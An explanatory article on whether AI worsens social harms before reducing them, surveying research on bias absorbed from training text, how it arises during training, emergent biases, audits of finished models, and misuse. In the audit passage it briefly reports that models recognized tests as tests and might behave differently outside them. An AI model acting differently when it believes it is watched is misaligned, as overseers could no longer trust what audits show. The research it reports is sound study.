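# Whether AI will worsen social harms before it reduces them: human bias in training data, and misuse

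## The claim and its parts

A common claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is that it will make society worse off for some years and then better off. The harm would come from two sources. AI systems learn from records that people have produced, so they would pick up human prejudice and error, and people would use the systems to cheat and hurt one another. Executives, computer scientists and psychologists have put forward versions of all or part of this claim, and they disagree about where the harm comes from and whether it will end.

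### Who makes the claim

Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, has put dates on the claim that AI will worsen social harms before it reduces them. In an interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* on August 4, 2025, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said that a "short-term dystopia" was inescapable. He expected it to last 12 to 15 years, with early signs in 2024 and a clear decline from 2027. He argued that AI will do harm by multiplying "the evil that men can do", just as a car multiplies the speed at which a person can travel and a computer multiplies the sums a person can do. He expects people to lose freedom and jobs, and power to become concentrated among a few people.

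Gawdat blames human values, and above all capitalism, rather than the technology, according to both Gizmodo's *The World Will Enter a 15-Year AI Dystopia in 2027* and Burleigh's (2025) *AI is gutting workforces*. Gizmodo quotes him as saying, "There is absolutely nothing wrong with AI." He therefore expects things to improve once people hand control to AI altogether, because the worst people will no longer hold it. His argument is somewhat inconsistent, since he calls the dystopia inescapable but also said that changing course was "completely within our hands". He calls it inescapable only because he doubts that humanity will pay attention in time.

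Others hold milder or darker views. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" and says it is deeply unclear whether social and political systems are mature enough to pass it. In NYU Tandon's *AI Models Are Behaving Unexpectedly*, Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, foresees "a really bumpy road" and possibly a better long term, provided the industry acts now. He was talking about models that come to behave like computer viruses, not about prejudice. Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender do not predict a recovery. In their February 2024 opinion piece for Scientific American, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they list wrongful arrests, fake pornography and housing discrimination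 as present harms, and argue that the longer AI keeps producing synthetic text, the worse off everyone will be.

The fullest academic statement about bias came in July 2026. It concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next word and then adapt to answer requests. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, make four assertions about them:

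- The bias is covert. A model disowns prejudice when someone asks about it directly, while prejudiced associations still steer its decisions.
- It is stronger than the bias of the people who wrote the training text.
- It grows with each generation of models.
- It passes to the people who work with the models.

Together, these form a loop in which biased outputs shape human decisions, the decisions produce biased outcomes, and the outcomes enter the text and feedback from which the next model learns. Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that cleaner data alone would not cure the bias, because models exaggerate the biases in their data and also acquire some that are not there. They add that humans have grown less biased over the centuries while models are becoming more so. The piece is a commentary written to alarm, and one of its three authors, Steven Lehr, declares equity in a company that works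 on removing bias from machine learning models.

This theory is nearly the opposite of Gawdat's. He attributes the harm to people misusing a sound tool, whereas this theory attributes it to a defect in the tool, whose owners may mean no harm. Both could be right, and the popular claim combines them, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### Terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a language model in stages. Developers first collect and filter training data, meaning the text, images, records or human ratings from which a system learns. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model processes billions or trillions of examples and picks up patterns that help it predict more of the same. The resulting model can continue a text but does not yet work well as an assistant. In post-training,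 developers adapt it to follow instructions and behave as they want, often by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Human judgment therefore enters through the text, the choice of what to filter out, and the ratings.

Bias here means a systematic difference, not justified by the task, in how a system treats or describes people of different groups. A program that invites more women than men to breast cancer screening is not biased in this sense, because the disease is far more common in women. Much of the disagreement over particular systems is about which differences the task justifies.

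The claim also covers scoring systems, which are older than language models. Courts, hospitals and employers have long used this software to rank or rate people by risk of reoffending, medical need or fitness for a job. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that two programs are involved and that people often confuse them. The trainer uses past records and a chosen outcome to produce the screener, which then scores each new person on that outcome. People choose both the records and the outcome to predict. If the police have arrested one group more readily than another for the same conduct, a screener built to predict crime from arrest records will score that group as more dangerous, even if its code never mentions race.

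The harm in that example can happen without anyone intending it. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm or deceive someone, as when a scammer clones the voice of a victim's daughter. The *Safety Report* separates misuse from malfunction, where a system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways. Unintended bias is closest to malfunction, though the report warns that its categories overlap.

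The distinction between bias and misuse determines what kind of remedy could work. Gawdat wants governments to regulate the use of AI and leave its design alone. He argues that no law can shape a hammer so that it drives nails but cannot kill, but the law can punish killing with a hammer. This is a reasonable approach to fraud, but it does little about a hospital that buys a skewed scoring system in good faith, because the flaw is in the system's design and there is no guilty party to punish. Conversely, removing all group bias from a voice-cloning program would not stop a swindler from using it. Some cases fall on the border between the two. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that algorithms give people new ways to express their own biases, and an employer who buys a hiring program because it happens to reject older applicants has crossed from bias into misuse.

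### Four claims in one

The popular claim contains at least four separate propositions:

1. AI models take over human bias.
2. That bias changes real decisions about people.
3. People misuse AI on a large scale.
4. Total harm rises first and falls later.

A reader can accept any of the first three parts of the claim and reject the others, and overturning each would take a different kind of finding.

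The claim that models inherit bias would be in doubt if careful tests, across many models and tasks, found that changing a person's name or sex made no difference to the output. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) report one such result in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They sent five models 40,726 requests in hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name. They had planned 36 comparisons in advance. At the usual threshold of one in twenty, about two of these would look significant by luck alone, so researchers who make many comparisons apply a stricter standard, and none of the 36 met it. When the researchers planted disparities of known size, the measurements tracked them, so the result was not simply due to an insensitive test. It is still not decisive, because the models nearly always recognized a transparent audit as an audit and might treat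 a request that does not look like one differently. Testing the stronger claim by Marin-Llobet and colleagues, that models exceed human bias, requires comparing a model with the people or text it learned from, since a model could be biased and still be less biased than its sources.

A biased output harms people only if someone acts on it, so the proposition about decisions would fail if people decided the same way with a system's advice as without it. Whether the decisions are worse than before is a separate question, which depends on how they compare with the decisions people actually make without AI. *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019) describes an experiment in which Mullainathan and the economist Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with invented résumés. A white-sounding name raised callbacks for interviews by 50 percent. A hiring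 program that gave white-sounding names a 20 percent advantage would be biased and would affect real people, but it would still be an improvement on those employers.

The harm from misuse is hard to assess mostly because it is hard to count. The *Safety Report* finds well-documented individual cases and a rising number of reported incidents, but little systematic data on how common or severe such crimes are, partly because embarrassed victims don't report them. Representative figures showing that AI plays a role in only a small share of fraud and abuse would count against the proposition. So would evidence that offenders had switched from old tools to AI while the number of victims stayed the same, since misuse would then have added very little harm. The lack of data does not establish either of these things.

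The predicted rise in harm is easier to test than the later fall. Researchers can in principle check the rise now, and the prediction is wrong if total harm stays flat or declines while AI use grows. The fall lies in the future, and without a date no finding could refute it, because any bad year can be assigned to the period before things improve. Gawdat's version is better than more cautious ones only in that it gives dates. It predicts a dystopia that starts in 2027 and lasts at most 15 years, which means the dystopia should be over by 2042.

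### Harm per use and total harm

People arguing about whether AI is getting safer often confuse two quantities. Harm per use is the average harm done each time someone uses a system. Total harm is that average multiplied by the number of uses. Total harm can rise while harm per use falls, if the number of uses grows enough.

In a hypothetical example, AI is used 100 million times in a year and causes 10 harms per million uses, or 1,000 harms in total. In each of the next two years, use triples and harm per use halves. After that, harm per use still halves every year, but use grows only 1.5-fold.

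| Year | Uses (millions) | Harms per million uses | Total harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 300 | 5 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 900 | 2.5 | 2,250 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 1.25 | 1,688 |
| 4 | 2,025 | 0.625 | 1,266 |
| 5 | 3,038 | 0.3125 | 949 |

In year 2, a developer could truthfully say that its product was four times as safe as at the start, even though the number of victims had more than doubled. If use is multiplied by *g* each year and harm per use by *s*, total harm is multiplied by *g* × *s*, so it grows whenever that product is above 1. In the first two years the product is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. After that it is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so total harm falls by a quarter each year. Because harm per use halves every year, total harm starts to fall when use less than doubles in a year.

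So harm will get worse before it gets better, without anyone's attitudes changing, if adoption is fast at first and later slows while each use keeps getting safer. Adoption has been fast. The *Safety Report* put the number of people using general-purpose AI at almost a billion about three years after ChatGPT launched. But Marin-Llobet and colleagues deny that each use keeps getting safer. If bias grows with every generation of models, and the harm from each biased decision grows with it, *s* is above 1. To bring total harm down, people would then have to use AI less, rather than just adopt it more slowly.

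The table also counts only harms in which AI had a part, and leaves out any that AI prevented. Suppose human officials had been making the same decisions with 12 harms per million. The 100 million uses at the start would then have replaced 1,200 harms with 1,000, and society would have been better off from the first day, even as the count of AI harms rose. If the new uses replace nothing, as when someone makes a fake nude of a classmate who would otherwise have been left alone, they prevent no harms that could offset the ones they cause.

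### The opposing position

Some economists and computer scientists start from this comparison with human decisions and are much more optimistic, because software may be easier to inspect and correct. The résumé experiment took months of setting up false telephone numbers and faxing applications before it produced a single data point, and it could not show that any one firm was at fault. When Mullainathan later studied a program that allocated health care, he and his colleagues could in effect test hundreds of thousands of times what it would do with a patient, and map the racial differences. People also invent reasons for their choices after the fact, often sincerely. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that with a scoring system, an investigator can change one feature of an applicant and see whether the score moves, and can look up which outcome the designers chose for it to predict.

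The benefits might also arrive immediately. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an analysis of decisions in New York about which defendants to jail before trial. An algorithm separated high-risk from low-risk defendants so much better than the existing process that the city could in principle have jailed 42 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine in ten of those in jail, would have gained most. The figure assumes that decisions follow the algorithm, and judges may not follow it.

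It is less clear how far the argument applies beyond scoring systems. A screener has one stated objective and a fixed set of inputs. A chatbot that an employer asks to compare two candidates has neither, although researchers can still swap the candidates' names and see whether the answer changes. The argument hardly applies to misuse, because being able to inspect a model does not stop a blackmailer from using it.

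Proponents such as Kleinberg and colleagues expect the gains from AI only where the law requires firms to store their training data and open their systems to examination. They think that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is among people. In December 2019, Mullainathan wrote that the key phrase was "proper regulation" and that the United States did not have it. By this reasoning, it is quite possible that AI will worsen social harms before it reduces them, and how long the harms worsen depends largely on how soon the rules are adopted.

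## How bias enters a language model during training

A language model begins pre-training with random values for its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, so it doesn't yet associate any word with another. Whatever it later associates with nurses, Italians or old people must come from training. The popular claim that models inherit these associations from people is about right for most familiar stereotypes, and researchers can now trace the process almost step by step. But some biases in finished models don't appear in the training data, so the models can't have copied them.

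### From word counts to associations

In pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the word that did come next more probable. After billions of these corrections, the model's probabilities roughly match how often words follow one another in the data. If the text refers to nurses as "she" more often than "he", a model that missed this pattern would predict the text less accurately, so training teaches it the stereotype in the same way it teaches it grammar.

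Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is a standard measure of how strongly two words go together. It compares how often the words *x* and *y* share a stretch of text with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(*x*, *y*) = log₂ [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*)) ]

Suppose that in a million short windows of text, "nurse" occurs in 1,000, "she" in 100,000 and both together in 300. If the words were unrelated, "she" would occur in a tenth of the "nurse" windows, or 100. The true count is three times that, so the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words is log₂ 3, or about 1.58. A PMI of zero means that two words occur together as often as expected by chance, and each additional point doubles the ratio of the actual count to the expected one. Suppose also that "he" occurs in 150,000 windows, but in only 75 of those with "nurse". The expected count is 150, so the PMI is −1. The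 gap between the two values, about 2.6, measures how much more strongly this text associates "nurse" with "she" than with "he".

An association learned from text can be accurate. Most nurses are women, so a program that guesses "she" for an unnamed nurse will usually be right. The association becomes a bias when the task gives no reason for it, for example when a model rates a man lower for a nursing job. Counting how often words appear together also misses what the writer meant, because "nurses" and "women" appear together both in a sentence that says all nurses are women and in one that calls this a myth. A language model uses far more context than a word count does and can in principle distinguish the two.

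### The word-embedding association test

Years before chatbots, researchers used word embeddings to find human stereotypes in the statistics of text. An embedding represents a word as a vector, a list of numbers that gives its position in space. One way to make embeddings, according to *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023), is to train a small network to predict which words occur together. Words that appear in similar contexts then end up close to each other. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.

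Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, published in *Science* in 2017, built a test on this measure. They modeled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists infer from people's reaction times how readily they link two ideas. Their version takes two sets of target words, such as flowers (*X*) and insects (*Y*), and two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant (*A*) and unpleasant (*B*). Each target word *w* gets a score for how much closer it lies to *A* than to *B*:

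*s*(*w*) = average cos(*w*, *a*) over *A* − average cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*

The effect size then compares the two sets of targets:

*d* = [average *s* over *X* − average *s* over *Y*] / standard deviation of *s* over all target words

If flowers averaged 0.10, insects −0.05, and the standard deviation were 0.10, *d* would be 1.5, a large effect.

Caliskan and colleagues used a purely statistical program to derive word vectors from ordinary web text, which *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) puts at 840 billion words. The vectors linked flowers with pleasant words more closely than insects, a harmless association. They also linked European-American first names with pleasant words more closely than African-American ones, a result that *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reproduced with much longer lists of attribute words. Nobody had to add this prejudice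 on purpose, because the program learned it from the text. Some of the other associations were accurate, such as those between female names and the occupations in which many women work.

The test has weaknesses. *A Bayesian approach* objects that studies of this type usually rely on short word lists, and that many include no neutral words for comparison. A more serious problem is that bias in a model's internal vectors does not always predict bias in its output, as Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) point out in their review of earlier work in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*. They also relay a warning against comparing such scores with human ones, because reaction times and angles between vectors are different quantities. The 2017 result therefore establishes that ordinary text contains enough information to reproduce human associations, but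 not how strongly those associations will affect the behavior of a system built on that text.

### When the bias appears

Word embeddings are the end result of training, and modern language models are much larger and go through several stages of training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined these stages one by one by testing more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model that its developers saved partway through training. Most came from OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion parameters) and Pythia, two model families whose developers publish checkpoints.

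Their measure relies on pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two. One sentence says that Italy is full of lazy people, for example, and the other that it is full of diligent people. Two existing collections, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, supplied 1,677 and 2,106 examples. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability:

Bias score = share of pairs in which log *P*(stereotyped) / length > log *P*(anti-stereotyped) / length

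Dividing by length keeps the model from favoring a sentence merely because it is short. A score of 50 percent is supposed to be neutral.

On CrowS-Pairs, the smallest OLMo 2 model scored 46 percent before training and 60 percent at the end of pre-training, after 1.9 million steps. Most of the rise came early. The score was 55 percent after 10,000 steps, about 0.5 percent of the way through pre-training, and 58 percent after 130,000 steps, 6.8 percent of the way through. It then stayed roughly level. Yahia and colleagues saw the same early rise in the other models they followed.

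The bias grew while the model was acquiring basic skill with language. Across 40 checkpoints, the bias score had a correlation of 0.90 with a measure of how well the model could guess the last word of a passage. This is weak evidence on its own, since any two quantities that climb early and then flatten will correlate. A second analysis is more convincing. For each pair of sentences, the researchers used a sample of the model's training text to compute the PMI between the group word ("Italy") and each of the competing words ("lazy" and "diligent"), counting words up to 40 places apart. They then tested whether the model leaned more toward the stereotype on pairs with a larger gap in PMI, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. This relationship was absent before training but present from step 2,000 onward, in both families and on both collections.

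The neutral line at 50 percent is less reliable than it looks, though. Before any training, when the model could not have learned any stereotypes, it scored 21 percent on the pairs about religion and 28 percent on those about sexual orientation. Only the wording of the sentences and the random starting values can explain those scores. By the end of pre-training, the religion score had doubled to 43 percent. Changes in the score are more informative than its level, because the final number alone would suggest that the model leaned slightly against religious stereotypes, when training had in fact pushed it a long way toward them.

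### Changing the data

To show that training text causes a model's bias, and doesn't just correlate with it, researchers have to change the text and see whether the bias changes too. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) reports such an experiment. The researchers further trained existing language models on Twitter posts by American partisans. The models took on the biases in those posts, which shows that training data can introduce bias.

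Taking it out by choosing better data is harder. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models of a billion parameters each, which differed in their training text while the design and the amount of training stayed the same. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Change to the training text | CrowS-Pairs, before and after | StereoSet, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Reddit from the Dolma collection | 56.2 → 56.3 | 61.0 → 60.4 |
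| Remove FLAN, a set of worked instructions, from Dolma | 56.2 → 55.3 | 61.0 → 61.4 |
| Keep the top 10% by quality of the Falcon+CC collection | 56.1 → 59.8 | 61.7 → 63.7 |
| Keep the top 10% by quality of the DCLM collection | 59.2 → 57.3 | 61.9 → 62.9 |
| Keep the top 3% of DCLM by a filter for educational text | 59.2 → 52.0 | 61.9 → 60.0 |

Removing Reddit, an obvious possible source of bias, barely changed the total scores. It brought the gender scores closer to 50 percent on both collections, while the race scores rose on one and fell on the other. Filtering for quality clearly worsened the scores for one collection of web text and had mixed effects on another. Oddly, a blend of three-quarters DCLM and one-quarter Dolma scored higher on StereoSet than either dataset alone.

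The last row deserves more attention than Yahia and colleagues give it. Strict selection of educational text cut the CrowS-Pairs score by seven points, to within the margin of error of neutral. The StereoSet score fell by only two points and stayed well above the neutral score of 50, so the filter did not remove the bias. Still, the result weakens the conclusion that the choice of data only replaces one bias with another. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that nobody can yet predict from a data set's description which biases it will strengthen.

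Chance also affects a model's bias. Yahia and colleagues compared ten small Pythia models trained on the same text, but in different orders and from different random starting values. Their total scores on the CrowS-Pairs bias test were within four points of one another, but their scores on physical appearance ranged from 46 to 65 percent. That category has only 72 pairs of sentences, so the difference is 14 pairs. A developer could not simply pick the fairest of the ten, because the model closest to neutral on one of the two test collections was not the closest on the other.

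### What post-training leaves in place

Developers do much of their work to reduce bias during post-training. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, this stage left the total CrowS-Pairs score unchanged at just under 60 percent, but the score for race fell from 60 to 56 percent and the score for nationality rose from 53 to 58. A model's conversational responses can become much more polite even if its score on these test sentences doesn't change. Tests of finished models can examine the gap between a model's statements about a group and its treatment of the group's members.

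To see whether post-training changed the machinery behind the bias, Yahia and colleagues used causal tracing. It runs each sentence through the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence normally, and the researchers record its internal state at every word and in every layer, meaning each successive stage of calculation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vector of the group word, so that the model has little to tell it which group the sentence is about.
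3. In the patched run, they keep the noise but restore the clean state at one word and one layer, and measure how much of the original preference for the stereotype comes back.

The preference is the average difference in log-probability between the stereotyped and the anti-stereotyped sentence. The share that comes back is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

which is 1 for full recovery and 0 for none. For gender stereotypes in OLMo 2, the clean preference was 0.241, and noise reduced it to about 0.145. Restoring the group word's state in the first layer recovered 70 percent of the difference, which brings the preference back to about 0.21.

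The researchers repeated this at every layer to map where in the model the preference arises. They mapped three models before and after post-training, and the two maps of each model looked much alike. They then transplanted states between the two versions of a model, in both directions, and a transplanted state restored the preference about as well as the model's own. The strength of the preferences changed somewhat, but in no consistent direction. Stereotypes about professions grew 14 percent stronger in OLMo 2 and 9 percent weaker in Llama 3.2.

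These results fit the view that pre-training creates the associations and post-training works on top of them. Yahia and colleagues mention an earlier study that also traced errors in reasoning, rather than prejudice, mainly to pre-training. But there are two reasons for caution. First, more than half of the preference in the example above remained despite the noise, so a good part of it may have nothing to do with the group. The model may assign one of the competing words a higher probability in any sentence. Second, post-training barely changed these models' weights. On a scale where 1 means that the weights point in the same direction as before, the typical similarity was 0.987 or higher, so it would have been surprising if post-training had rebuilt the models' internal mechanisms.

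The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, and the tracing covered only models of 1 to 1.5 billion. Leading commercial models are far bigger, and heavier post-training might change them more. The sentence pairs date from 2020 and 2021 and measure how probable a sentence is, which is quite different from a decision about a person. Yahia and colleagues also tried BBQ, a multiple-choice test with questions about people. The smaller models tended to choose particular answer letters regardless of the question, so their bias scores were near zero and made them falsely appear fair.

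### Biases with no original to copy

Marin-Llobet and colleagues doubt that cleaner data would be enough, partly because models can exaggerate the bias in their data. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites a 2017 finding that programs for labeling pictures showed more gender bias than the pictures they had learned from. Simply choosing the most likely answer can cause this. Suppose that 70 percent of the cooks in a set of photographs are women, and a program must name the sex of cooks whose faces it cannot make out. Its best guess is "woman" every time, so 70 percent in the data becomes 100 percent in the output.

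A model can also infer a preference from choices that don't show one. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which trade one for one. In one experiment they added that people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, 28 over 26, and so on. Anyone would take the larger sum, so these choices do not show that people prefer Tenits. The models then chose between a lottery that paid 10 units of one currency or the other and a sure amount in one of them. They took the sure amount more often when it was in the currency that people had reportedly chosen. In its written answers, GPT-4o attributed a preference to people in every run. The models favored that currency less when doing so would have halved their expected payoff.

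In another experiment, the models read that participants in a study were loss averse, meaning that they weighed losses more heavily than equal gains. The models then became more loss averse, and to the same degree whether the study had 10,583 participants or 43. Yechiam and Tarabeih found a similar effect with the abstracts of scientific papers. They estimated that GPT-4o weighed a loss 1.09 times as heavily as an equal gain when it had read nothing, 1.79 times after reading the abstract of a paper that reported strong loss aversion and treated it as a bias, and 1.04 times after the abstract of one that found hardly any.

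The experiment with papers is weaker evidence because its instructions limited the models to the information in the text, so a model that copied the text was arguably following instructions. The currency experiment is better evidence because it had no such instruction. Both experiments put the information in the prompt, so they show how a trained model uses what it has just read. It is a guess that training on millions of documents works the same way. Both experiments also concern money rather than social groups. If the guess is right and also holds for social groups, text that documents a stereotype to condemn it could strengthen the stereotype in the model, and removing hateful text would not be enough to prevent bias.

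Invented groups offer a cleaner test, since no training text can contain prejudice about people who do not exist. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, had models play a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. The player advises the mayor of a fictional city on 40 vacancies. Each vacancy draws one applicant from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The player picks one and learns at once whether the hire succeeded. There are four types of job, with doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors as typical examples. The player is not told that every applicant has a 90 percent chance of success in every job.

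The researchers measured how far each group ended up in its own corner of the labor market. Their stratification index is

2 − average entropy of the groups' job distributions

Entropy measures spread and reaches its maximum of 2 bits when a group's hires divide evenly among the four types. The index is therefore 0 if every group gets an even mix, 1 if each group gets just two types in equal numbers, and 2 if every group gets only one type of job. Fair random hiring scores 0.25, because 40 hires rarely divide evenly by chance. People scored 0.84, the leading models of the time averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83.

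The bias arises from a failure to explore. An early success with a Tufa doctor makes another Tufa doctor look like the safe choice, and because the success rate is 90 percent, the player seldom has a reason to try anyone else. Newer and larger models did this more than their predecessors. Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as the older Claude 3 Haiku, although newer models usually do better on standard bias tests. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw sharper inferences from past outcomes, which helps in most tasks.

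They also checked whether the names carried associations by testing whether the same group got the same jobs in every game. For most models it did not, so each game produced its own hierarchy. Claude Sonnet 4 was a partial exception. When it answered without reasoning first, its assignments were more consistent from game to game than people's were, so the names or the order in which the applicants appeared may have had some influence.

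The game's artificial setup favors this result, because all applicants were equally good and the player lost nothing by sticking with one group. When Wu and colleagues lowered the chance of success to 10 percent, most models spread the jobs more evenly. In a variant about placing refugees, information on age and education had a similar effect. Telling the models to be fair helped only somewhat, but a bonus for variety worked far better. Each hire earned 1/(1 + *n*) points, where *n* was the number of people from the same group already in that type of job. With this bonus, almost every model spread the jobs more evenly than random hiring would. If the groups had differed in education, the same bonus could have reduced the number of successful hires.

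No model inherited the belief that Tufas make good doctors from its training data, but the models may have inherited the tendency to settle on a choice too early, which produced that belief and also appears in people playing the same game. The experiment shows that removing known stereotypes from the data would not make a model safe to put in charge of a long series of decisions about people.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues' other example is a preference for text written by machines. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) borrowed the design of experiments on job discrimination. They had language models choose between two items, such as consumer products or scientific papers, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models favored the items described by a model. Choosing the better-written text would not be bias, so the finding depends on how human readers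 judge the same pairs. Laurito's group and a critic later discussed the choice of human judges, among other things, in a published exchange.

Models seem to share a preference for model-written text, rather than each preferring its own. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzed the data by sorting the choices according to which model had written the description and which had made the choice. Models did not detectably favor descriptions they had written themselves. Other researchers have found that models rate their own summaries above those of other models, so whether models favor their own text may depend on the task. A fairly simple possible explanation for a shared preference is that a model writes by picking words it rates as probable, and models trained on much the same web text tend to rate the same words as probable. In that case the preference comes from training,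 even though no person who contributed to the data ever held it.

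## Tests of finished models with matched pairs

Researchers usually use a matched-pair test to find out whether associations from training change how a finished model treats people. They give the model two inputs that differ only in a sign of group membership and compare the answers, the same method Mullainathan and Bertrand used in their résumé experiment. The results vary by task. Models reproduce old stereotypes when they sort words or judge a speaker's dialect, but many recent ones slightly favor women and Black applicants when they screen résumés.

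### One résumé, two names

Suppose a researcher invents a résumé for an office assistant. She sends it to a model twice with the same job advertisement, once under the name Emily Walsh and once under Lakisha Washington, and asks whether to interview the applicant. The rest of the text is identical, so a different answer must come from the name or from chance. Because a single pair proves little, researchers repeat the test with thousands of résumés, advertisements and names.

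The usual result is a gap in percentage points:

gap = (share of white-named applicants invited − share of Black-named applicants invited) × 100

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran 24,024 pairs through GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The model invited only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. Pairs in which both applicants got the same answer cancel out, so the gap in invitation rates is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. If the name had no effect, the 1,396 split decisions would divide about evenly, and chance alone would almost never produce a split of 953 to 443.

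The 2.12-point gap looks small when measured by invitations but larger when measured by rejections. The model invited 91 percent of all applicants, or roughly 92 percent of those with white names and 90 percent of those with Black names. White-named applicants got about 2 percent more invitations, but the model turned down about 10 Black-named applicants for every 8 white-named ones. Names are also imperfect signs of race. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that a name can also suggest education, income and citizenship.

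### Models that pass direct questions

GPT-4 did well on the standard bias tests of its time. On BBQ questions that can't be answered from the text given, it correctly chose "not enough info" 98 percent of the time. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), Bai, Wang and colleagues suspected that such questions were too direct, because people who sincerely endorse equality can still act on stereotypes. They adapted the Implicit Association Test for chatbots and published a version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

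In their test, the model gets two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words, and must write one of the names after each word. The score is

bias = share of Julia's words that fit the female stereotype + share of Ben's words that fit the male stereotype − 1

The score is 1 for a completely stereotyped split, 0 for an even one and −1 for the reverse. In one run, GPT-4 had to write "girl" or "boy" after each of 14 school subjects. It wrote "girl" after seven, including five in the humanities, and "boy" after the other seven, including five sciences, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. When it divided 16 words between "white" and "black", it put all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black", for a score of 1.

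Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found a bias on 19 of them. The two exceptions were Asian and Hispanic names. The perfect score for "white" and "black" probably overstates the racial bias, since English also uses "black" and "dark" for gloom unrelated to people. The bias was smaller but still present when African and Arab names replaced the color words.

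The researchers added tasks that more closely resembled decisions about people than sorting words does. GPT-4, for example, wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then had to recommend one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. It more often recommended the white candidate as the executive. Across the eight models, decisions went against the disadvantaged group more than half the time, though the bias was weaker and more variable than in the word task. When both tasks were in one prompt, the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high for each additional point on the word task. This link is less impressive than it looks, because the model's own word list was already in the text when it made the decision and could have influenced it.

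The format of the question made a large difference. When GPT-4 gave yes-or-no answers about one person at a time, it was about as likely to assign desirable roles to members of disadvantaged groups as to others, but it was still less likely to assign undesirable roles to members of advantaged groups. A task with two people and two jobs forces the model to choose between them, so even a slight bias can affect the decision. Which format is the better test depends on whether the employer ranks applicants against each other or checks each against a standard.

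### Dialect as a hidden cue

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) left out names and all mention of race. They compared tweets in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, with tweets in standard American English. Some pairs had the same meaning. In one, for example, the first tweet began "I be so happy" and the second "I am so happy". The researchers put each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says this tends to be" and measured the probability the model gave to continuations such as "lazy" or "intelligent".

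The test covered 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that the models linked most strongly to African American English resembled those that white American students had chosen for Black people in the 1930s. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7 percent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 percent of those who used standard English. When the defendants had committed first-degree murder, the models sentenced 27.7 percent of the African American English speakers to death, compared with 22.8 percent of the standard English speakers. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text indicated that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not explain the results.

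Courts don't decide murder sentences from a tweet, and the percentages are averages that include models as old as GPT-2, so the results are better evidence of the direction of the bias than of how much harm any current system would do. The contrast with direct questions is more informative. When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave leading adjectives that were all positive, but the adjectives they linked to the dialect were all negative.

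Post-training seems to have produced this split. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor, GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had further trained on human ratings. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favorability of the open stereotypes rose from 0.22 to 1.05, while that of the covert ones went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that chance could explain. Raters can penalize an insult to Black people, but the common collections of ratings contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects alike.

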